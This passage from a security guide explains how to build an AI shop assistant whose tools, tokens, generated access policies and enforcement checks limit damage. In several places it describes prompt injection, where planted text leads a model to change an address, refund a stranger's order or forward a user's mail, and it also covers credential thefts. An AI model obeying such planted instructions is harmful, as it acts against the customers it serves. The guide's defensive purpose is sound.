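Many services also use models to look for signs of theft in their event logs, which record logins, devices and account changes. In one example from Meta, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might find each event harmless, but Meta says its AI identified the combination as a takeover and stopped it.

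Some invented numbers show how weak signals add up. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is a takeover. A new location is 20 times as common in takeovers as in honest sessions, a password change 30 times and a profile edit 10 times. If the signals are independent, the odds of a takeover are

1/10,000 × 20 × 30 × 10 = 0.6

which is a probability of about 38%. The true figure would be lower, because the signals also occur together in honest sessions, for example when somebody loses a phone while travelling.

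Attackers can also hide a signal, as the people who took over Instagram accounts did by making their connections appear to come from near the victim's home. Without the factor of 20 for a new location, the probability in the example drops to about 3%. Meta reported in December 2025 that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, but it credited AI and security tools together and published no error rates for the scoring.

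Even 38% is too low to justify locking an account, since most of the people locked out would be honest, but it is high enough to justify asking for stronger proof (step-up authentication). NIST similarly treats risk scoring as a supplement to the standard checks. The shop can therefore add a check when a score is suspicious, but it shouldn't remove any when a score is reassuring. If it skipped the emailed code whenever a login looked ordinary, it would be relying on the score to grant access, and a thief could avoid the code by imitating an ordinary login.

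Conventional statistical models suit this work well because most of the data is numbers and categories. A language model is more useful for explaining a suspicious session to an analyst. But giving it raw logs exposes it to prompt injection, because visitors control the text in some fields, such as the browser's user-agent string.

### Chatbots and human help desks

Human support staff can also be deceived or bribed. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers deceive them into giving away accounts, and The Next Web mentions thieves who bribed phone company staff to transfer victims' numbers. The same Next Web article therefore overstates how reliable human agents are when it asserts that one would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address on an Instagram account. Neither article gives error rates, so they don't show whether the chatbot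 was worse than the people it replaced.

If Meta's explanation is right, a clerk using the same software could have made the same mistake by typing in the address the caller gave. Neither a clerk nor a model should be able to choose where a recovery code goes.

Strict recovery rules turn away some real account owners. For these cases, the shop can give its staff a slower procedure, with a waiting period and warnings sent to every address on the account. This is safer than letting staff waive the rules for a convincing caller, which would also help persuasive attackers.

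### Changing an email address in the shop

In a safer design for the shop's email change, the model only collects the request, and ordinary code obtains the proof. For a logged-in customer, it works like this:

1. The customer asks for the change in the chat, and the model writes `request_email_change(new_address)`. The tool has no input for the account, which the code takes from the login session, or for a claim that the customer has proved her identity.
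2. The code sends a random, single-use link to the address already on file. The message follows a fixed template that shows the new address and explains how to reject the change.
3. The customer opens the link on a page outside the chat and confirms. If she has set up two-factor authentication, the page asks for the second factor as well.
4. The code checks that the link is unused, hasn't expired, and belongs to this account and this new address. It then sends a second link to the new address, in case she mistyped it.
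5. Once she has opened the second link, the code makes the change, notifies both addresses and logs which proofs she gave. For the next week, she can reverse the change from the old address.

If any step fails, the old address stays in place.

Nothing the customer types in the chat counts as evidence of identity. A thief who has seen her parcel may also know her date of birth and what she ordered last week. The model's assessment that she sounds genuine doesn't count either. The confirmation takes place outside the chat so that the model never handles the link and customers don't get used to giving codes to anything that looks like a support window.

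A locked-out customer has no session, so she needs a different tool. The assistant she reaches can only call `start_recovery(account)`, which sends a reset link to the verified address on file, and it can't change that address. The tool has no input for a destination, so developers don't have to remember to compare addresses. Meta's promised check would also work, but Meta would have to include it in every new route to the reset system. The assistant gives the same reply whether or not the account exists, so strangers can't use it to find out who has an account.

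If the customer has lost access to her old mailbox too, she can use a saved recovery code or a second address that she verified earlier. If she has neither, staff can start the slower procedure. Some honest customers won't get through it and will have to open a new account. A shop can probably accept this, since these customers lose little more than their order history, but a bank can't. This is one reason for a bank to check identity documents when a customer opens an account.

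This procedure also protects against the planted instruction that made the model change a logged-in customer's address. The instruction now only triggers an email to her, showing an address she doesn't recognise. An attacker could send her many such emails, hoping she eventually clicks the link, so the code should limit the number of requests per day. If the attacker can already read her old mailbox, the emailed link gives no protection, and she needs a second factor that can't be reset through that mailbox.

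## Choosing whose authority the assistant acts with

In the email-change procedure, the tool takes the account from the login session, so the model can't choose whose address to change. The tool still has to call the shop's other systems, which accept the call because of its credential. The developers can give the assistant its own credential, lend it the customer's, or issue a new one that names both. Their choice limits what anyone who hijacks the assistant can reach.

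### Three credentials compared

The quickest option is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The developers let it read every order, refund any order up to $200 and change any customer's address, and they store its key with the assistant. The tools can limit each call to the logged-in customer by adding that customer's number. If every tool does this, a manipulated model can't use them to act on other customers' accounts, but a thief who copies the key can bypass the tools. If the shop has 100,000 refundable orders averaging $50, the thief can refund $5 million.

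Forwarding the customer's own token confines the assistant to one account. But the token also lets the assistant do things a refund doesn't require, such as buying things with her saved card, because it covers everything she can do on the website. The order system can't distinguish her requests from the assistant's, so the log shows that customer 4471 refunded the kettle, whichever of them did it. The danger also grows with the user's rights. ServiceNow's agent created a new administrator because it was working for someone the platform took for an administrator.

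With delegation, the assistant gets a token that names both parties and carries only part of the customer's authority.

| Credential | Reach of planted text that fools the model | Reach of a thief who copies the credential | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | Every customer, unless the tools filter by session | Every customer | The assistant |
| Customer's own token | Whatever the tools offer, on her account | Everything she can do on the website | The customer |
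| Delegated token | The delegated actions, on her account | The same actions, until the token expires | Both |

Delegation takes more work, because the shop needs a server that issues such tokens and an order system that can process them. Some jobs, such as a nightly check for late parcels, have no customer to delegate access. That check needs a service account, but one that can only read delivery dates. A shop that can't build delegation yet can at least split its service account, so that the key for reading orders can't be used to issue refunds.

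### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used a chatbot's credentials to steal data from hundreds of companies, without having to manipulate the chatbot itself. Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, chats with visitors to a company's website and passes sales leads to the company's customer database, which is often hosted by Salesforce. To do so, it held an OAuth token for each company's database. Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

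From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used Drift's tokens to export Salesforce records in bulk. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the exported text for passwords and cloud access keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

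Drift's tokens worked like service accounts, one for each company. Website visitors couldn't have delegated authority to Drift, since they have no rights in a company's sales database. Narrower permissions would have helped, because a program that records sales leads has little need to export support cases. Restricting where the tokens could be used would also have helped. Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, said the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce data and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

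A similar breach followed in April 2026. According to OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), attackers who had compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, used it to get into the internal systems of the web-hosting company Vercel, where they exposed more credentials. Companies that connect such a tool therefore depend on its maker's security as well as their own.

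### The intersection rule

An assistant should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the assistant may do it and the current task needs it. If U, A and T are the three sets of permitted actions, the effective permission is

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

For the kettle refund, the sets look like this:

| Scope | U: customer 4471 | A: the assistant | T: the kettle refund | E: effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
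| `orders.read` | Her own orders | Any order | Order 90312 | Order 90312 |
| `refunds.create` | Her own orders, up to the price paid | Any order, up to $200 | Order 90312, up to $60 | Order 90312, up to $60 |
| `email.request_change` | Her own account | Any account | Not needed | None |
| `cards.manage` | Her own cards | None | Not needed | None |

If an attacker uses planted text to make the model try to change the customer's address or refund a stranger's order, the request now fails. The attacker can only cause the refund the customer already wanted. Comparing only the scope names would give `orders.read` and `refunds.create` with no limits on the order or amount, so the comparison has to include those limits.

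The shop's staff can set U and A in advance, but the task often becomes clear only during the conversation. If the model decides what the task is, planted text can make it choose a broader one, and T no longer limits what the assistant can do. Ordinary code should determine the task from something the customer does outside the chat, such as pressing "Problem with this order" on the page for order 90312. If she only types a complaint, the assistant can use only `orders.read` until she presses a button that shows the order and the amount.

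The rule helps less when the user is an employee. A support worker may read every order, so U is large and the protection has to come from A and T.

### How a token carries these limits

OAuth 2, the usual standard for such tokens, lets a program act for people without receiving their passwords. Suppose the customer uses a shopping assistant from another company. The assistant's application sends her browser to the shop's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it is requesting. She logs in and approves them. The server sends her browser back with a single-use code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The application then attaches the token to each request to the order system, which checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the action.

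The shop's own assistant can skip the consent page, because the customer has already logged in to the shop. It can use token exchange, a way of trading one token for another that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define (the standard is also known as RFC 8693). For the kettle refund, the exchange works like this:

1. The application sends the authorisation server the customer's token, the assistant's own token, the name of the order system and the scopes it wants.
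2. The server checks both tokens and whether the assistant may act for this customer. Her token can name the parties allowed to exchange it, in an entry called `may_act`.
3. The server removes any scope that the customer or the assistant lacks, or that the task doesn't need.
4. It issues a new token, which in simplified form contains:

```
sub:      customer-4471
act.sub:  support-assistant
aud:      order-system
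scope:    orders.read refunds.create
exp:      14:05
```

5. The application sends this token to the order system, which checks it and applies the refund rule to customer 4471.

The `sub` entry identifies the customer, and `act.sub` identifies the assistant acting for her. Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that the application gets impersonation instead of delegation if it sends only the customer's token. The new token then identifies only her, so leaving out one field makes the log misleading again. The standard also leaves the third step to the server's policy, so a server that copies every scope into the new token still complies.

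The entry `aud`, for audience, restricts where the token works. Under another standard, RFC 8707, the application names the service it wants to reach, and the authorisation server issues a token for that service. If the assistant also tracks parcels with a courier, it needs a separate token for the courier's system. An attacker who breaks into that system can copy the token, but the order system will reject it. The protection fails if a developer reuses the order system's token for the courier, because the attacker can then copy a token whose audience is the order system.

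Scopes are only labels, so the token above doesn't limit the refund to one order or to $60. RFC 9396 adds structured details to a request, for instance:

```
type:        order_refund
actions:     create
identifier:  90312
max_amount:  60.00 USD
```

The standard provides the structure and some common fields. The shop has to define others, such as `max_amount`, and program the order system to enforce them. The shop also has to account for repeated use, because the assistant can normally use a token any number of times until it expires, and ten refunds of $60 would each be within the limit. The refund rule has the same gap because it compares each refund with the price paid and ignores earlier refunds. Its condition should read `amount ≤ order.paid − order.refunded`.

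A short lifetime, here five minutes, limits how long a thief can use a copied token. It also limits how long a token keeps working after access is withdrawn, because many services check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. But OAuth applications often also hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens for weeks or months, and anyone who steals a usable refresh token can do the same. The shop's assistant doesn't need one, since it can repeat the exchange while the customer is logged in, but it stops working whenever the authorisation server is down.

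Developers can also bind a token to a cryptographic key that stays on one machine. A thief who copies only the token then can't use it elsewhere, though an attacker who controls the machine can still use it.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

These tokens don't need to be in the model's context, which is the text the model receives. The model writes `refund(order = 90312, amount = 60)`, and the application attaches the token afterwards. If the token were in the context, an attacker could try to get the model to repeat it in a reply or put it in a web address. The token could also end up in chat histories and the model provider's logs.

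Secrets can also get into the context by accident. A failed call may return an error message that includes the token, so the application should remove credentials from tool results before the model reads them. Customers type passwords into support chats, and companies' staff pasted keys into the records that the Drift attackers searched. An assistant that can run commands on a developer's computer may be able to read tokens stored in files there, even if no one puts them in its instructions.

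Hiding a token from the model stops the model from revealing it, but the model can still use it through its tools. A hijacked model can, for example, request any refund the token authorises, so the token's permissions have to be narrow even if the token stays secret.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of its AI tools to reach its engineers' computers. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers posed as recruiters in September and persuaded an engineer to download a coding test containing malware onto his work computer. On October 20, they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the computers of two engineers who worked on the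 wallets, the systems that hold the currency.

One of those machines held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used credentials stolen from that machine's owner to deploy a container from the other engineer's computer. The container ran a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes, five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP.

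The published accounts don't list the AI tool's permissions. It may have had its own right to run commands or install software on staff computers, which anyone with access to the tool could then have used. Or it may have had only the first engineer's rights, and the attackers used it to send his colleagues something harmful. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation slightly better, but a company might do that after any such breach. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) mentions a planned review by outside experts, with no timetable.

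The accounts do not show that the tool had access to the wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the sequence of events later in the article shows that they used it to reach the engineers' systems. They drained the wallets with stolen credentials. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the tool the only new element in the attack. He lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional elements.

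That permission probably mattered more than the AI tool. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers didn't need the keys, because they could submit transfers from a container inside the system and the signing service, a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, would approve them.

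Binding the stolen credentials to the engineer's machine would have stopped the attackers from using them on his colleague's computer. It might not have stopped the theft, since the attackers had compromised both machines. Requiring a second engineer to approve any deployment to the wallet system would have been a stronger defence.

Cutting off the attackers' access also took time. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, and that Binance had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. The shop should know how to revoke its assistant's credentials, and rehearse doing so, before it needs to.

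### The Model Context Protocol

Many assistants also use tools that other organisations run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client in the assistant's application calls them.

Developers shouldn't assume that every MCP server checks who is calling. The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional. It recommended its rules for servers that clients reach over the web, but advised against them for local servers that exchange text directly with the application. A local server typically takes its credentials from the computer it runs on, so it may have far more access than the task requires.

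The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is dated July 28, 2026. Descope (2025), in a post it has since updated, calls this version the most significant of several revisions to the authorisation rules. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to name the MCP server it wants to use when it asks for a token, as RFC 8707 provides. The MCP server must check that each token it receives was issued for it. Both rules are necessary because some authorisation servers don't support audience restriction, so a client can name the right server and still get a token that isn't tied to it. The MCP server should refuse such a token.

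The protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. Suppose the shop runs an MCP server for refunds that has to call a payment company. The easiest way to make the call would be to forward the token it received, but this works only if the payment company accepts tokens meant for the refund server. Anyone who obtained such a token could then call the payment company directly and avoid the refund server's limits. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) explains that the audience entry prevents one service from being tricked into acting as another.

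Token passthrough also makes the log unreliable. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, says that forwarding a user's token obscures who is calling and creates a confused deputy. The payment company would see the customer's token and have no record that the refund server made the request.

The refund server should instead exchange the token for a new one that is addressed to the payment company and names both the customer and the server, or use its own account with the payment company after checking the customer's rights. In May 2026, tianpan.co noted that MCP left this second step to developers, that a request for token exchange support was still open, and that companies were improvising.

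This step is hardest when the services belong to different organisations. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes deployments in which users, clients, servers and the services behind them may be spread across different organisations. The payment company's authorisation server has to trust tokens from the shop's, and the two companies must agree on that beforehand because no setting in the assistant can replace their agreement.

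### Finished standards and drafts

The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has published standards for all the basic token mechanisms, and none is specific to AI. Work on agents is less advanced.

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for comment. It covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST proposes to build a demonstration from commercially available products and turn it into a practical guide. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to the programme for a November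 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The paper sets no requirements, so developers can't comply with it yet.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a useful survey of existing methods and open problems, but not a specification. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published it in October 2025. The long-term questions it lists include access control for large numbers of agents, identities designed for agents, and delegated authority.

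In a current IETF proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to record who acts for whom across different kinds of token, so companies rely on their own conventions. Under the proposal, a token would separately identify the registered application, the person who gave permission and the agent using it. The token would also label each actor's type, so that a service could apply different rules to people and agents. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard, and the version of April 30, 2026 was set to expire on November 1.

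| Document | Status | Use for a developer now |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2, RFC 8693, RFC 8707, RFC 9396 | Published IETF standards | Build on them, after checking which ones the authorisation server supports |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Current version of the protocol | Follow it when connecting to MCP servers |
| OpenID Foundation paper, October 2025 | Survey and agenda | Background reading |
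| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Draft | No requirements yet |
| OAuth Actor Profile, April 2026 | Individual draft | Don't depend on its details |

The shop can already record the customer in `sub` and the assistant in `act`, because RFC 8693 defines both uses. If the IETF later adopts finer labels for agents, the shop can add them to its tokens without changing whose authority the assistant uses.

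## Using a model to write access policies

A delegated token identifies the customer and the assistant acting for her, but the order system still needs a rule to decide whether to pay. Whoever translates a manager's sentence into such a rule must know both the business and a specialised language, so teams increasingly ask a model to do it. SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift* notes that a model can write complex policies in seconds, but that a single missing condition can undo an organisation's least-privilege rules.

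### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing access rules in a language designed for them and keeping them in their own files, so that staff can review, test and update them separately from the application. Cedar and Rego are two such languages. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Cedar as open source. Open Policy Agent, an engine that makes access decisions for many other programs, uses Rego.

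A Cedar policy is a set of permit and forbid rules. Each rule covers certain principals (whoever is making the request), actions and resources, and can add conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A schema lists the types, attributes and actions that rules may use, and a validator rejects rules that use anything else. Rego is more general. Its rules compute an answer from structured data, and the policy author has to set the default answer. Rego has no equivalent of Cedar's schema, as Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reparo* (2026).

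The model writes the policy before deployment, and an ordinary policy engine then makes each decision, typically in under a millisecond according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. Customers can't change the engine's decisions by arguing, so writing policies is a much safer job for a model than deciding refunds itself. However, any mistake in the policy applies to every matching request until somebody corrects it.

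### A refund rule without its ownership condition

Suppose the manager writes, "Support may refund a customer's own orders up to $200 within 30 days." In Cedar, this could become:

```
permit (
  principal == Assistant::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  context.amountInCents <= 20000 &&
  context.daysSincePurchase <= 30
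};
```

The application sets `context.customer` from the login session. A model that overlooks the word "own" might write this instead:

```
permit (
  principal == Assistant::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  context.amountInCents <= 20000 &&
  context.daysSincePurchase <= 30
};
```

Both versions are valid Cedar, and both allow the refund for the broken kettle. But the shorter one lacks the ownership condition, so anyone who opens a chat can have the assistant refund any order from the last 30 days. It also lets through the planted instruction to refund a stranger's order. Tests that only check that legitimate refunds go through would miss the problem.

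### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in the shop | Likely effect | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The ownership line is missing | Too much access | A request the policy should refuse |
| Invented attribute | `resource.buyer`, where the schema has `owner` | The rule has no effect | Validation against the schema |
| Wrong action or role | Every support worker may refund, instead of the one assigned to the case | Too much access | A request from the wrong person |
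| Default that allows | A Rego policy sets no default answer | Requests that no rule covers may go through | A request that no rule covers |

Dropped conditions are hard to spot in exceptions. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of finance managers who may issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the corporate network. A natural translation has one rule for approved invoices and another for the corporate network. The exception is meant to lift only the approval requirement, but if the second rule leaves out business hours, managers on the network can also pay invoices at midnight.

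Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during a decision, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). An invented or missing attribute in a permit rule can therefore lock out legitimate users, and one in a forbid rule can let through requests that the rule was meant to block. Validation catches most of these errors before deployment, including reading an optional attribute without first checking that it exists.

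*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes models turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It also warns that a Rego rule with no default returns "undefined" when it doesn't match, which some enforcement code may treat as permission. The paper counts it as an error when a model translates a prohibition into a default refusal with no explicit deny rule. The default refuses the request at first, but a broader allow rule added later would override it.

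Invented attributes may be rarer than the warnings suggest. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found none in the 77 policies they compared most closely. But this is weak evidence about direct prompting, because the model received no schema, so it is unclear what would have counted as an invented attribute.

### How often generated policies are right

A validator can confirm that a policy is well formed, but not that it has the intended meaning. Recent studies measure these two properties separately. One of these studies, *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), compares direct prompting with a system that checks each draft and sends it back to the model for repair.

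| Study and model | Task | Valid policies | Correct by the study's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 375 Cedar scenarios | 97.9% | 33.6% of policies |
| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | The same 375 | 100% | 30.7% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna prompted directly | 200 Cedar requirements | Not reported | 66.0% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | The same 200 | 98.5% | 89.0% of policies |
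| Mostofa and colleagues, two models | 53 Cedar repositories | 99.1–100% after repair | 82.0–86.5% of test requests |
| Mostofa and colleagues, two models | 100 Rego repositories | 99–100% after repair | 76.3–80.2% of test requests |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Claude prompted directly | 372 sentences into Rego | 20.7% | 15.3% of policies |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Claude in a pipeline | The same 372 | 54.0% | 50.3% of policies |

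The last column mixes different measures. A policy that decides 86% of test requests correctly is still wrong, so the repository scores are not better than the 66% above them.

Zhou and colleagues give each scenario a set of checks, about eight on average, and a policy must pass them all. Some checks limit what the policy may allow, and others require it to allow certain requests. Both models erred towards too much access. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of those for insufficient access, while Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4% respectively.

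Software generated those checks with the help of a model, and reviewers inspected only a sample, so some of the "wrong" policies may be right. In the 200-case test, 19 of 197 generated sets of checks conflicted with a reference policy. These conflicts are too few to explain a failure rate of two-thirds, but they are a reason to treat the exact scores with caution. Even in the more favourable test, a third of directly generated policies were wrong.

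Mostofa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write policies from the code, comments and documentation in public GitHub repositories, without showing them the developers' own policies. Two other models wrote the test requests from the same material, and people judged 91.5–96.9% of a sample of 390 to be correct. Their software rechecks a test whenever the policy's decision differs from the expected one, which may raise the scores. Agreement was at least 98% in a third language, OpenFGA, where most tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

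On 12 Cedar repositories, agreement fell from 91.9% with all the source material to 57.9% with documentation alone, because many rules exist only in code or comments. A comment in one bookshop's code grants a named publisher access to someone else's book, and the software treats it as a real exception. Anyone who can edit such comments can therefore influence the policy, which is another reason to review it.

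Between 40.6% and 55.7% of developers' own policies also failed validation, depending on the language. This doesn't prove that people write worse rules than models, since some failures had trivial causes. In one monitoring product, adding a small configuration file made all four policy files valid.

The threefold improvement that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report comes mostly from the pipeline attempting more sentences. The direct prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 sentences. On those 77, it passed every check 74.0% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the pipeline. The direct prompt left out the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one. This is the same error as in the shop's refund rule, though five policies is a tiny sample. The pipeline looks for phrases such as "their own records" in the sentence and sends the policy back if it has no ownership condition.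 A shop could easily copy this check, although it doesn't verify that the condition is the right one.

Showing a model which checks its policy failed helps more than just asking it to try again. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, until 42.9% of its policies were correct. That share rose to 64.0% when they showed the model the failed checks with example requests, but only to 45.3% when they told it just that the policy had failed.

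### Reviewing a generated policy

A review should test the policy's meaning without relying on the model that wrote it. For the refund rule, it could go like this:

1. Before generating the policy, write down the expected decisions. The assistant may refund $200 on the customer's own order on day 30. Then change one fact at a time: another customer's order, $200.01, day 31, a different program asking. The policy should refuse each of these.
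2. Validate the policy against the schema, then run the expected cases through the policy engine.
3. Use a solver to find requests that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, and the reverse.
4. Have the person responsible for refunds approve the difference, looking at concrete requests as well as code.
5. Replay last month's requests against both policies and explain every changed decision.

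A person should write the expected cases, or at least check them. If the same model writes the policy and the tests, it may overlook the word "own" in both. Using a different model for the tests reduces this risk, but Mostofa and colleagues caution that two models working from the same material can still make related errors.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a model that judges whether the policy matches the original instructions. This model may catch an omission, but it shouldn't replace the engine or the human reviewer. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked reasoning models to predict how AWS policies would decide 20 requests, half of which the policies allowed. The models were right 59–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but the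 engine gives the exact answer.

In the same study, models explained 587 policies and then rebuilt them from the explanations. Most of the reasoning models recovered an equivalent policy 86–94% of the time. One did so only 36% of the time, even though its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, so a fluent summary is poor evidence that a policy is right.

Replaying old requests against the new policy is a good way to find honest customers it would refuse. Replay can easily miss cases where the policy allows too much, because last month's log may contain no attempt to refund a stranger's order. The log also has to include the facts behind each decision, such as the order's age and refund history, because they change.

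### What a solver can prove

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of, while a solver can cover every possible request by searching for values that satisfy a logical formula or proving that none exist. Cedar's designers limited the language so that software can translate every policy exactly into such a formula, according to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced it. The two Rego studies relied on tests.

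Let N be the set of requests that the new policy allows and O the set that the old one allows. The solver searches for a request in each of two sets:

N ∖ O (access gained) and O ∖ N (access lost)

If N ∖ O and O ∖ N are both empty, the policies are equivalent. If only N ∖ O contains requests, the new policy is more permissive, and if only O ∖ N does, it is less permissive. If both contain requests, the policies are incomparable, and a reviewer needs to check the newly allowed requests as carefully as if the policy had only become more permissive. For the refund rule without its ownership condition, the solver might find a request from customer 4471 for a $60 refund on customer 5120's order.

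AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows why reading a policy's code isn't enough to check it. In its example, a developer splits a photo-sharing rule into three simpler ones, including one that forbids access to private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the comparison tool reports that it is less permissive, because the new prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

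A solver normally returns one example of a difference between two policies, which may not show how much access has changed. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built a tool that describes the whole difference between two cloud policies as a short text pattern. A model simplifies the pattern, then the software measures how closely the result matches the exact version and uses the exact version if the match is too poor. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

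A first policy has no older version for comparison, but the shop can write short policies that set its limits. Let F contain requests that the policy must allow, and C everything that it may allow. The solver then checks that

F ⊆ N ⊆ C

If C includes only refunds on the customer's own orders, the policy without the ownership condition fails.

AutoCedar builds the limits a policy must satisfy from small statements that a person or a model approves one at a time, and it finalises them before the model writes the policy. A solver proved that all 197 policies AutoCedar completed in the 200-case test satisfied their limits, but 19 were wrong because the limits were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the limits only required access that the reference policy refused. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

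The proof also depends on the facts the application supplies. If a developer fills `context.customer` from the model's tool call instead of the login session, the solver can't detect the mistake, because the policy itself is correct.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers argue that asking a model to write policies is paradoxical. If the requirements are complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can translate them, and if they are ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. This explains why a solver can't replace a manager in checking the policy, but the argument goes too far, because a manager who can't write a complete specification can often still recognise a wrong decision when shown one.

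The manager's sentence about refunds also omits the shop's existing limit, which caps each refund at the price paid minus earlier refunds. A policy that follows her sentence exactly would allow a $200 refund on the $60 kettle. The solver would report this as new access, but it can't determine whether she forgot the limit or wanted to let support compensate unhappy customers. Somebody has to ask her.

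## Checking every tool call outside the model

A policy engine protects the shop's money only if every refund request reaches it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out an action, instead of relying on a model to decide whether the action is allowed. Those systems should check every request that arrives through a tool against the security policy, as the principle of complete mediation requires.

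### What OWASP means by excessive agency

OWASP lists excessive agency among the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. It is a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, regardless of why the model went wrong. A planted instruction and a misread order number can lead to the same bad tool call, so the same check has to deal with both.

In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant summarises a user's incoming email. The developer chose a mail plug-in that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the model into searching the mailbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, giving the plug-in a read-only token, or making the user press "send" on every message. These remedies address, in order, the three causes OWASP identifies: excessive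 functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Limiting the sending rate would only reduce the damage.

In August, OWASP published the 2026 edition of the list, which moves excessive agency from sixth place to third. The advice seems to have changed little. NTT Data's *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* (2026), a Japanese column that compares the two editions, finds no special additions to the entry and concludes that a risk that experts had already described has now appeared in practice. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a vote by practitioners and the rest to data from 6,639 incidents. Third place therefore mostly reflects expert opinion, although the incidents support it.

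Invicti also quotes the new edition's general advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. They should also assume that attackers can discover the model's hidden instructions, including any refund limit written there.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for a security company, recommends placing a policy enforcement point between the model and anything downstream, according to Constantin's article in The Next Web (2026). In September, OWASP announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard, which extends OWASP's guidance towards checks that run while an agent is working.

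### The path of a refund call

For the shop's refund tool, the enforcement point could work like this:

1. **Parse the call.** The tool accepts an order number and an amount above zero, and nothing else. The code rejects a call with a missing, extra or malformed value instead of guessing what the model meant.
2. **Fill in the identity.** The code takes the customer number from the login session. It takes the card that will receive the money from the original payment record.
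3. **Look up the facts.** The shop's database supplies the order's owner, price, purchase date and earlier refunds. The code ignores anything the conversation contains about them.
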